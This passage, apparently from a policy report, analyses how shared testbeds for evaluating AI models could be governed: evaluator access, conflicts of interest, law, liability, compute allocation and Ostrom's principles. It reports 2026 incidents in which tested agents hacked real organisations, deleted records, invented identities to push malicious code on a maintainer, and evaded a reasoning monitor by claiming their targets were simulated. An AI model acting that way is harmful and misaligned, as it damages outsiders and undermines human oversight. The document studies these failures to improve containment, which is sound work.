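METR has considerable authority over design, because it can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI has authority over the infrastructure. For the first stage of Apollo's work, OpenAI supplies the models, training records, tools and compute. A shared testbed could offer evaluators standard contract terms and money for salaries, but it would have no machines to contribute here.

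Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer trial. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its two reports, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

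Critics said this was not employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage employees who want to report a problem discreetly. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

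Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. He pointed out that OpenAI's announcement mentions its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, but not Altman's promise.

By the end of November, the programme had produced contracts but no findings. Apollo's team of six will work for four months, so its reports are unlikely before March 2027. As for Anthropic, NPR reported in November only that the company had said it would set up such a programme.

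### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between the pledge and the contracts, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dispute over why it dismissed them is about what a developer's staff may tell outside evaluators.

In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The Free Press Journal, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI accused them of passing confidential material to an outside safety organisation. The reports did not identify the material or the organisation.

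The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

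Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That had not happened by November, when METR was one of the four assessors.

The dispute matters to evaluators whoever is right, because they depend on the developer's employees to tell them which records exist and which tests failed. Employees who are unsure what the rules allow will say less. An access agreement could reduce this risk by listing what staff may discuss and protecting anyone who keeps to the list. It would need to bind the developer's managers as well as the evaluator.

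### Who pays the evaluators

Developers can support an evaluator with fees, free compute or the prospect of future business. SecureBio's rule against funding that depends on results addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still soften a report in the hope of being invited back.

Goodfire shows how close an assessor can become to the developer it assesses. Mowshowitz writes that its assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its independence. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

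LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* (2026) argues for evaluators whose revenue does not depend on the developer. LayerLens sells evaluation services, so it would profit if customers agreed, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A testbed could do this by charging every participating developer a fixed fee under a multi-year contract and paying the evaluators itself.

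### What the law requires

Most of the access described so far depends on the developer's goodwill, but some legal duties are beginning to apply. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them and test them against attacks. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also commit to giving independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for these models. According to LayerLens, the office can demand documents and run its own technical evaluations.

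From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

These duties give outside evaluators only limited access. In Illinois, the developer will commission its own auditor, who can check compliance largely by reading records, without running the model. The European code covers qualified evaluators, so a university group that sends a developer an unsolicited application may still get only the version of the model that the developer sells to everyone.

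A federal law could change the American rules before the first Illinois audits. US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup Week of July 20 2026* (2026) says the bill would require independent third-party audits and set national standards that override conflicting rules. If it passed, the Illinois requirement might survive only where it agreed with the federal one.

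## Who answers when a test harms outsiders

In 2026, several AI agents under test broke into the systems of organisations uninvolved in the tests. In most of the known cases, one company built the model and a contractor called Irregular ran the simulated network that the model was supposed to attack. A shared testbed would divide the work similarly. UK AISI had a similar incident in an environment it controlled itself.

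### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic supplied the models without their usual safety filters and told them they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment did have it. Anthropic attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, which neither noticed for months.

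Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing its own records. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July. When it published its account, it had still not reached one of the three victims. The other two had not detected anything.

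In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) gave a more serious account of the incidents. Its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed some that also had internet access. A fourth incident, from January, was found among these in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. It also reported that one model had deleted records during its attack, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July. It had originally described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, but it now believes the models were reckless and too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real.

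By then Anthropic had notified all the parties it considered affected, but it is unclear who they were. In one incident, harmful software that the model had published ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, which Anthropic counted among the three victims, but Anthropic did not say in July who owned the other 14.

Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is more useful than blaming the contractor, but it is a promise to fix the tests and does not include compensation for the victims.

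Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the main changes. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test, ends the run and alerts a person. It also paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside testers, then resumed them under new conditions. Testers must normally keep the test off the internet, check this before every evaluation, tell the model which targets are permitted, and monitor it live. These conditions are sensible, but the pause also shows that one contractor's mistake can interrupt the work of evaluators who had nothing to do with it.

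### One contractor, four developers

Irregular had run tests in the same environment for other developers. It told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that one of its models had also broken into a real website. OpenAI said the affected parties had been notified but did not say when. It promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on the scope of a test, monitoring, stopping rules and incident reports.

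Meta confirmed a similar break-in on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. Meta had neither confirmed this nor released a full incident report when EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) appeared later that month.

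On 7 August, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta to say by 7 September when it had detected the break-in, when it had told the victim, and whether its staff had monitored the test live. No public reply is known.

Google was the last of the four developers to confirm a break-in. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Google also said it had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google's Heather Adkins says Google made sure the three companies knew, but gives no date.

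ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google argued it had no need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked. Gemini had stopped by itself in each case. That is a reasonable point about the model, but Gemini had already entered someone else's system by the time it stopped. Other evaluators would also have known to check their own tests if Google had announced the incident earlier.

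In its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular accepted that "human oversight" had led it to give a fictional target the same name as a real website. It promised more manual review of what models do, clearer written agreements with customers about each test's set-up, and repeated checks of the names it uses. It says it made sure the affected parties received notice, but it gives no dates and no total number of incidents.

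Irregular also argued that the public disclosures all concerned one underlying issue, not materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that a shared cause does not make a single incident. Woodward's way of counting is the one that matters for the victims, because each needs its own notice and has its own losses, even if one repair fixes the cause.

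### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI configured its own tests and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

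In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The behaviour began on 25 July. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended every run within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day. Before publishing, it also notified GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agents had contacted.

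UK AISI accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. An investigator who looked only at the OpenAI runs would have missed where the token came from. If the two agents had belonged to different projects at different sites of a shared testbed, neither site would have had the whole record.

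### Duties to assign before a test

The parties to these tests had often left it unclear who would check the network, watch the agents or tell the victims. A testbed could assign the main duties in its contracts as follows:

| Duty | Centrally managed testbed | Federated testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits | The operator sets them and checks them before each run | Each site enforces common limits, and the operator checks every site before the test starts |
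| Live monitoring | The operator watches all the traffic | Each site watches its own traffic and sends alerts to the operator at once |
| Power to stop | The operator can stop any run | Each site can stop runs on its own machines, and the operator can stop them everywhere |
| Record keeping | The operator keeps network logs and a list of all runs; the evaluator keeps the agents' transcripts | Sites keep network logs in a common format; the operator keeps the list of runs; the evaluator keeps the transcripts |
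| Notice to victims | The operator sends it | The site whose machine sent the traffic has a short deadline, after which the operator sends it |
| Independent investigation | An outside body, named in advance, examines the operator too | One outside body has access to the records at every site |
| Compensation | The operator pays first and recovers the money from whoever was at fault | A common fund pays first and recovers the money from whoever was at fault |

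The evaluator should also state which targets are permitted and confirm that the task has a permitted solution. Some of UK AISI's instructions wrongly led agents to believe there was none. The developer should tell the operator about any reckless behaviour it has already seen in the model.

Central control leaves fewer places where someone can make a mistake, but each mistake can affect more tests. Suppose each of ten sites has a 1 percent chance of accidentally leaving an internet connection open. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one site does so is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent. A single operator might have only a 1 percent chance, but its mistake could affect every test on the testbed, as Irregular's affected four developers. A central operator therefore needs someone else to check its work, such as an evaluator who tries to reach the internet from inside the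 test environment before the test starts.

Monitoring a hacking test is difficult because the test is supposed to produce attacks. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Suppose 10 runs out of 100,000 go wrong, and a monitor catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Staff would receive about 1,009 alerts, of which only nine would be real.

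A closed test is easier to monitor because any traffic leaving the test network is a warning sign, whatever the agent is trying to do. Network records also don't depend on what the agent writes. Anthropic tried out a monitor that read the models' reasoning, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim that everything was a simulation as true.

A testbed should also name the person who receives each alert and let that person stop the run without asking anyone else. According to a letter that US Representative Casar (2026) sent to Anthropic, an internal OpenAI team saw unauthorised communication between agents in late May, well before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody escalated it.

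Early detection may help victims more than a strict deadline for notifying them. These are the delays that the published dates allow one to estimate:

| Case | From incident to discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | About three months | Three days at the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | About seven months | Not public |
| UK AISI | Up to three days | Up to seven days |

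A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have made almost no difference in the first case. Monitoring that detected the connection on the first day could have saved the victim three months. A public complaints page like PlanetLab's would not have helped the two victims who had noticed nothing.

With good records, an operator can find incidents that the monitors missed. Anthropic overlooked its fourth incident because its first search did not cover every run with internet access. Casar complained that Anthropic had not said whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, or who was responsible for reviewing them. An operator that kept a list of every run and its network access could search all the runs after an incident. Because the transcripts might contain private test questions, the operator should need a specific reason to open them and should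 record who reads them.

### Who investigates

Anthropic changed its explanation of its models' behaviour, which is a good reason not to rely on the first account from an organisation involved in an incident. It had published quickly so that others would know about the incidents, and its early explanation relied heavily on the models' statements that they believed the internet was simulated. In later experiments, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its targets were real, and the model often continued anyway.

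METR argues that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement lasts an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. UK AISI also said it intended to have METR review its incident. As of 23 November, METR listed no published report on either organisation's incidents.

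METR is a credible investigator, but it evaluates models from both Anthropic and OpenAI and depends on their cooperation. A testbed could reduce this dependence by choosing its investigator before any incident, paying for the work from a common fund and requiring every participant to cooperate. The contract should let the investigator publish its conclusions without the operator's approval, after removing details that would help an attacker.

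### Who pays the victim

None of the organisations promises compensation in its own reports. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes three ways public policy can deal with harm by AI agents. The first is ordinary liability law, which lets victims sue whoever caused the harm. The second gives companies immunity from liability if they take precautions such as independent audits. The third is a no-fault scheme, which pays victims quickly without first deciding who was to blame.

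Ordinary liability gives everyone on a testbed a reason to be careful, but a victim would struggle to use it. In the Irregular cases, the developer wrote the instructions, the contractor ran the network and the model chose the target. The owner of the damaged web server might spend more finding out who was at fault than repairing the server. Immunity would encourage precautions, but it could leave a victim with nobody to sue if the precautions failed.

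A no-fault fund is the best first step for a testbed. The fund would pay for the victim's repairs and then recover the money from whoever had broken the rules, so careless participants would still bear the cost. If a testbed expects one incident in every 200 risky tests, at an average cost of $400,000, it would need to collect $2,000 per test. Developers and contributors should pay most of this, because even a modest charge could exclude a small evaluator. The fund would also need insurance or a large reserve, since a single attack on a hospital could cost far more than the average.

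Compensation from the testbed would not settle every legal question, because it could not prevent a prosecution. The Record noted in August that the incidents could raise issues under computer misuse and data protection laws. It was unclear whether any authority had opened an investigation or any victim was considering legal action.

### A safe harbour for evaluators

Evaluators can also face penalties for tests that harm nobody. Someone who checks whether a model will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it for forbidden information. This may look exactly like misuse to the developer, which might close the evaluator's account or threaten to sue for breaching its terms of service. Even if the threat is weak, a university may tell its researchers to stop.

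A safe harbour would protect evaluators who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. It could prevent a developer from suing over the test, closing the evaluator's account because of it, or both. Around mid-2024, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, published a proposal for Congress to create one for generative AI research as part of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on researchers' access to online platforms. The proposal also included rewards for people who find safety flaws. According to the proposal, companies did not test their models adequately after release, and few had kept a 2023 promise to encourage outsiders to look for problems.

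A law would protect evaluators better than a developer's voluntary promise, because the developer could not withdraw the protection after an embarrassing result. But neither would give evaluators access to a model's weights or to a version without safety filters.

A developer's promise also doesn't change anyone else's rights. GitHub confirmed that the agents in UK AISI's tests had violated its terms of service. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had promised never to close UK AISI's accounts, GitHub could still have closed those on its own platform. On a shared testbed, a safe harbour would also need to cover the operator and the contributors. Otherwise, a legal threat against them could end a test even if the evaluator was protected, as happened in PlanetLab's BitTorrent dispute.

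The most serious objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. A developer cannot easily tell the two apart by their questions, and a rule against closing accounts might give an attacker more time. Advance registration would help, but it would also tell the developer who was testing its model. A testbed's operator could solve this by checking the evaluators itself and vouching for their accounts without naming them. The operator would also have to decide disputes about whether an evaluator acted in good faith, because a developer could use that power to withhold protection from its critics.

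The testers in the 2026 incidents, UK AISI and Irregular, were professionals with no apparent wish to harm anyone, so good intentions are too weak a condition for protection. A safe harbour for tests of agents should also require live monitoring, prompt notice to victims, and either a closed network or a justification for internet access. It would protect evaluators who met these conditions from the developer's claims, but victims could still bring their own.

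Congress does not appear to have enacted the proposal by late November 2026. The practices Anthropic set for outside testers in August impose duties on them but include no promise to protect those who break a rule by accident. A testbed could offer some protection without a law by requiring each participating developer to agree not to sue evaluators who follow an approved plan, and to ask the operator before closing an evaluator's account. If the developer suspected misuse, the operator could suspend the account for a day or two while it checked. Evaluators testing a model from a developer that had not joined could still rely only on that developer's ordinary terms of service.

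## One evaluation worked through under each design

This section uses a hypothetical case to compare how much compute an evaluator would get from a central pool and from a federation, and how much of that compute would depend on the company under test. All the figures are invented.

Five organisations contribute a total of 1,000 GPUs (graphics processors) to a testbed. The developer of the model under test supplies 400, a university 200, a government 200, a cloud company 150 and a charity 50. The developer has published the model's weights, so the testbed can run the model itself. In 14 days, a public agency will decide whether to adopt the model. An outside evaluator wants to find out before then whether the model can carry out cyberattacks.

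The evaluator plans ten attempts at each of 150 tasks. Each attempt takes five hours on eight GPUs, so the test needs 150 × 10 × 5 × 8 = 60,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). To finish in 336 hours, the evaluator must keep about 179 GPUs running continuously.

### How many hours each design supplies

In the central pool, the operator reserves 25 percent of every contributor's GPUs for safety tests, and owners may not preempt them. In the federation, each owner lends the 30 percent of its computing time that its own users leave idle, and preemption wastes a tenth of what it lends. The evaluator is the only guest in both systems. The available GPU-hours are therefore:

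- central pool: GPUs × 336 × 0.25
- federation: GPUs × 336 × 0.30 × 0.90

| Who takes part | Central pool | Federation |
|---|---|---|
| All five contributors | 84,000 | 90,720 |
| Everyone except the developer | 50,400 | 54,432 |
| The developer is out and the government refuses this test | 50,400 | 36,288 |

Both designs supply enough compute for the evaluation when all five contributors take part. Without the developer, the central pool falls short by 9,600 hours and the federation by 5,568. The shortage is the same whether the developer leaves to obstruct the test or the operator excludes it to keep the test independent.

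The government can refuse the test only in the federation, where each owner can turn down a project. It might refuse because one of its own departments already uses the model. In the central pool, its contract requires it to accept every test the operator approves.

These shortages would weaken the evaluation by different amounts. If the model solves a task on one attempt in ten, ten attempts give the evaluator a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one success. With 50,400 hours, the evaluator can make eight or nine attempts per task, and the chance falls to about 59 percent. With 36,288 hours, it can make only six attempts on most tasks, and it would see no success on more than half the tasks of this difficulty.

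### Assumptions that would reverse the comparison

The federation delivers 27 percent of the machines' time, slightly more than the central pool's 25 percent. It loses that lead if preemption wastes more than a sixth of the lent time, or if owners can spare less than about 28 percent of their machines' time, and neither would be surprising. About 30 percent of the runs that Zhang and colleagues recorded on the Open Science Grid ended in preemption, though they counted runs, not hours. If preemption wasted 30 percent of the lent hours, the federation would supply 70,560 hours with all five contributors and 42,336 without the developer.

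The evaluator would also get fewer hours from the federation if scientists from other fields used some of the idle time. If they used a third of it, the evaluator would get 60,480 hours, which is barely enough even with the developer's machines.

When the government objects, the central pool gives the evaluator more hours than the federation only because the contract prevents the government from leaving. If the government could leave that pool too, the evaluator would get 33,600 hours, fewer than in the federation.

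A contributor that leaves partway through disrupts the evaluation less than one that leaves at the start. The central pool supplies 6,000 hours a day with the developer and 3,600 without it, so the evaluator can still finish if the developer stays for the first four days (4 × 6,000 + 10 × 3,600 = 60,000). In the federation, the developer needs to stay for only a little over two days. Both figures assume that the evaluator uses every available hour from the first day. If it spends four days setting up, it will need all five contributors for the remaining ten.

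### Rules against contributor influence

A developer that supplies 40 percent of the machines can pressure an operator just by hinting that it might leave. A reserve fund would weaken that threat by letting the operator buy the missing hours from a commercial cloud. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, covering the central pool's shortage would cost $28,800, and covering the federation's worst shortage of 23,712 hours would cost $71,136.

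The operator could instead raise the central reserve from 25 to 30 percent, which would supply 60,480 hours without the developer. But contributors would give up another 50 GPUs all year, worth about $1.3 million at the same price. The fund is cheaper unless shortages occur almost every week.

The fund must hold its money before a dispute begins, because a developer that withdraws its machines can also stop its payments. The cloud company could also abuse the fund by withdrawing its 150 GPUs, which supply 12,600 hours to the test, and selling the same hours back for $37,800. To prevent this, the operator could refuse to buy from any contributor that had withdrawn in the past year. The operator would also need to agree on a price and guaranteed capacity in advance, since cloud GPUs may be scarce when it needs them.

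A ban on withdrawing machines during a test would keep all 84,000 hours available. Cautious contributors might respond by offering fewer machines, but the test could still run with a somewhat smaller central pool, because 715 GPUs would be enough if all of them stayed. The easiest way around the ban is to leave before the test begins, so contributors should have to give notice longer than the whole process from application to final run.

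A contributor could also leave its machines in the pool and slow them down, for example with prolonged maintenance. The operator could detect this by running a standard program on every machine each day, and could charge the contributor for hours it failed to deliver. Contributors would still need to be able to disconnect a machine in a real security emergency, but the operator should decide when the emergency is over.

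A cap on each contributor's share is of limited use because it shrinks the pool. If nobody could supply more than a quarter of the pool, the developer would have to cut its contribution to 200 GPUs and the pool would shrink to 800. The central pool would then supply 67,200 hours with the developer and the same 50,400 without it. The developer's departure would remove fewer hours, but only because the operator had already turned away half the developer's machines. With five contributors, a 20 percent cap would require all of them to give the same amount. Since the charity has only 50 GPUs, the pool would shrink to 250.

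Contributors can also evade a cap through their partners. If the cloud company owned a large stake in the developer, the two together would control 55 percent of the pool. The operator would do better to accept all 1,000 GPUs but promise evaluators only the hours that would remain if the largest contributor and its partners left. In this case that is 37,800 hours, so the operator would know from the start that the fund might have to buy another 22,200.

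Excluding the developer from allocation decisions does not by itself reduce the available compute. The committee would lose some technical knowledge, but the developer's engineers could answer questions about their machines without learning which projects wanted to use them. The rule is harder to enforce if the test runs on the developer's own machines, because the developer's administrators could see the jobs, interrupt them or copy the questions. A test of the developer's model should therefore run on the other four contributors' GPUs, which again leaves the evaluator with 50,400 hours.

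The contributors could close this gap with a swap. The evaluator needs about 179 GPUs, and the other four contributors reserve 150. They could lend 29 more for two weeks and move the displaced work to the developer's 100 reserved GPUs. The contributors would give up little, but the swap requires jobs that can move between sites and owners willing to run them on the developer's machines. If the developer then withdrew, the other contributors would postpone some of their own work, but the evaluator would lose nothing.

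### Matching the design to the evaluation

The cyberattack test needs long runs and tight control of the network. Other evaluations have different needs:

| Kind of work | Central pool | Federation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated benchmarks | Suitable, but uses reserved time that other tests may need more | Suitable if runs are short and scores do not depend on a machine's speed |
| White-box study of public weights | Suitable, especially if several groups share one copy of a large model | Suitable for models that fit on one machine |
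| Tests using hazardous knowledge | Suitable if the operator has a secure site | Suitable only at a single secure host |
| Agent tests with network risk | Suitable if the operator controls every network connection | Unsuitable unless the operator can stop jobs at every site |
| Tests in local languages | Suitable if local groups control the questions and scoring | Suitable, because local groups can run and score the tests themselves |

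For benchmarks, the federation is usually the better choice, because an interruption costs a short job almost nothing.

The central pool is better for large models. Each copy of a model with 405 billion weights needs at least 11 GPUs. If a copy cannot span two sites, the central reserve can keep about 20 copies loaded. In the federation, the charity has 15 idle GPUs on average, enough for one copy, but researchers would have to reload the model each time the charity reclaimed its machines.

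Under either design, less compute is available for evaluations that involve hazardous knowledge, because they can run only at secure sites. Suppose only the government's site is secure enough for questions about biological weapons. A quarter of its 200 GPUs would take 50 days to supply 60,000 GPU-hours. To finish in 14 days, the government would have to lend almost 90 percent of its GPUs. The operator could pay for a second secure site, but the questions could then leak from either one.

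Agent tests involve a similar trade-off. A central pool spread across five buildings has five networks to close, so the operator should use as few sites as possible. The cyberattack test would take 25 days on the university's and the government's reserved GPUs alone, so the operator would have to either miss the agency's deadline or close the networks at more sites.

Tests in local languages may need very little compute. The national AI institutes' Kiswahili tests of leaks and fraud took 312 runs. Who writes the questions and who judges whether an answer is harmful matter more than compute, and neither task has to be done where the machines are.

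### EuroHPC: common rules on locally run machines

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers with European and national money, and local centres run them. According to its *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), the EU established EuroHPC JU in 2018, and its board consists of the European Commission, 35 participating states and three private members.

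The 2021 regulation that governs EuroHPC, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, divides control between EuroHPC and the hosts of its machines. As adopted, it made EuroHPC the owner of the largest machines and a co-owner of mid-range ones. A host operates each machine under a contract that covers access, quality of service and liability. The EU's share of the computing time matches its share of the cost, up to 50 percent on the largest machines and 35 percent on mid-range ones. The remaining time goes to the states that support the host.

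Suppose the testbed's operator had paid for 35 percent of each contributor's machines on similar terms, and gave the evaluator all of that time. The four contributors other than the developer would supply 70,560 hours, more than enough for the test. But at $3 per GPU-hour, 35 percent of their 600 GPUs is worth about $5.5 million a year, so only a testbed with a large public budget could work this way.

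Under EuroHPC's 2021 text, nobody may sell, transfer or decommission one of the largest machines until at least five years after it passes its acceptance test, unless EuroHPC closes. This would prevent a host that disliked an evaluation from removing the machine in response, but it does not guarantee that any evaluation will run without interruption.

The ordinary application process would be too slow for the 14-day test. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, researchers from universities, public bodies and companies can apply for free access through its calls. An undated guide from the University of Stuttgart says that applications for the largest allocations open twice a year and take reviewers three months to assess. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* lists smaller allocations for testing software, but the evaluator would need far more than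 a trial allocation.

ENCCS (2021), Sweden's competence centre for supercomputing, explains that the board can make an exception to the ordinary process and grant a small share of time without a call. The regulation also requires EuroHPC's executive director to grant direct access when the EU requests it for certain emergencies or for security. An urgent test of a dangerous model might qualify, but the evaluator would have to persuade the EU to make the request.

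The rules on responsibility are clearer for the organisations involved than for outsiders. EuroHPC is not liable for damage a host causes while operating a EuroHPC machine. The hosting contract sets the host's liability and gives the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes between EuroHPC and the host. The court can settle a long dispute about money, but it is unlikely to act in time to restart a two-week test.

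In January 2026, the EU added rules for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that consortia will build and run with public support. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) lets the EU pay up to 17 percent of the investment in a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, or buy computing time of equal value in advance. One or more participating states must at least match this. Some of the EU's time must be reserved for EU-funded research projects, with guaranteed availability and scheduling priority. An evaluator on such a project would have much the same protection as in the central pool.

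A gigafactory consortium could include an AI developer, which would raise the same conflict as the developer's 400 GPUs. The regulation requires stronger conflict-of-interest safeguards for members that supply the technology infrastructure, but this requirement doesn't cover a member whose model is under test. A public body must approve any significant change in the gigafactory's purpose and any change of control that affects public interests, but the regulation doesn't require its approval for decisions about individual projects. Evaluators would need a rule in the hosting contract that keeps a developer out of decisions about tests of its own models. EuroHPC's draft contract for hosts of mid-range machines already includes a conflict-of-interest clause (EuroHPC JU, 2022).

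### Ostrom's nested organisation

EuroHPC resembles a form of organisation that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in long-lasting irrigation systems, fisheries and forests. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalls comparing systems that had survived with systems that had failed. She found no specific rules that explained success, so she looked for more general regularities and proposed eight design principles.

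The eighth principle, nested enterprises, applies to shared resources that are parts of larger systems. Small groups make some decisions, and larger bodies handle matters that affect several groups. In an irrigation system, for example, the rules for dividing water among the main branches may differ from those for farmers along a single channel.

Ostrom also reports that Michael Cox assessed 33 studies of her principles and judged 24 moderately or highly supportive, four neutral and five negative. This is reasonable evidence that the principles help explain why some shared resources last, but only indirect evidence for computing, because the studies concerned natural resources and the tally covers all eight principles together.

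Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies Ostrom's principles to AI and calls EuroHPC the clearest existing example of nested organisation in computing. He adds that neither EuroHPC nor NAIRR lets users govern themselves in the way Ostrom had in mind. One of her principles is that most people affected by the rules should be able to take part in changing them.

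Two of the principles suggest how to limit a large contributor's influence without treating it unfairly. Ostrom argues that benefits should be in proportion to what people contribute, so a developer that supplies 40 percent of the GPUs has a good claim to extra computing time for its own research. But she warns that rules made by a local elite will mainly benefit that elite. A testbed could allocate time for ordinary research in proportion to the machines each contributor supplies, but divide the votes on its rules equally between contributors and evaluators.

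Ostrom found that successful systems often begin with very small penalties, which show everyone that violations are noticed. A contributor that delivered 90 percent of its promised hours might first receive a public notice, then have to pay for the missing hours, and lose its own access only if the problem continued. These penalties work better against late maintenance than against deliberate obstruction, because a developer with plenty of its own compute has little to fear from losing access.

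Ostrom also gives reasons not to put everything under one authority. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, cites studies of Nepalese irrigation and of forests around the world that challenge the idea that governments always manage such resources better than users do. People at a site are likely to know more than a distant operator about its machines, language and legal risks.

But farmers along an irrigation channel all need the water, whereas a developer taking part in a testbed may be better off if an evaluation of its model never finishes. Sites can reasonably decide how to run their own machines, but the common rules have to prevent a contributor from refusing a test because of its possible results.

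### The same test under a mixed design

A mixed design could assign the decisions as follows:

- The operator admits evaluators, allocates the committed time, sets network limits and can stop any run.
- Each site maintains its machines, protects the data it holds and decides whether to lend idle time beyond its commitment.
- Evaluators choose the questions and scoring, and work with local groups when a test depends on a language or a country's laws.

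Suppose every contributor commits 15 percent of its GPUs to the operator by contract. This uses up half of the time that would have been idle. The owners lend the other half voluntarily, and preemption still wastes a tenth of it. The evaluator would get these GPU-hours:

| Situation | Central pool | Federation | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five contributors take part | 84,000 | 90,720 | 95,760 |
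| The operator excludes the developer | 50,400 | 54,432 | 57,456 |
| The operator excludes the developer and the government objects | 50,400 | 36,288 | 48,384 |

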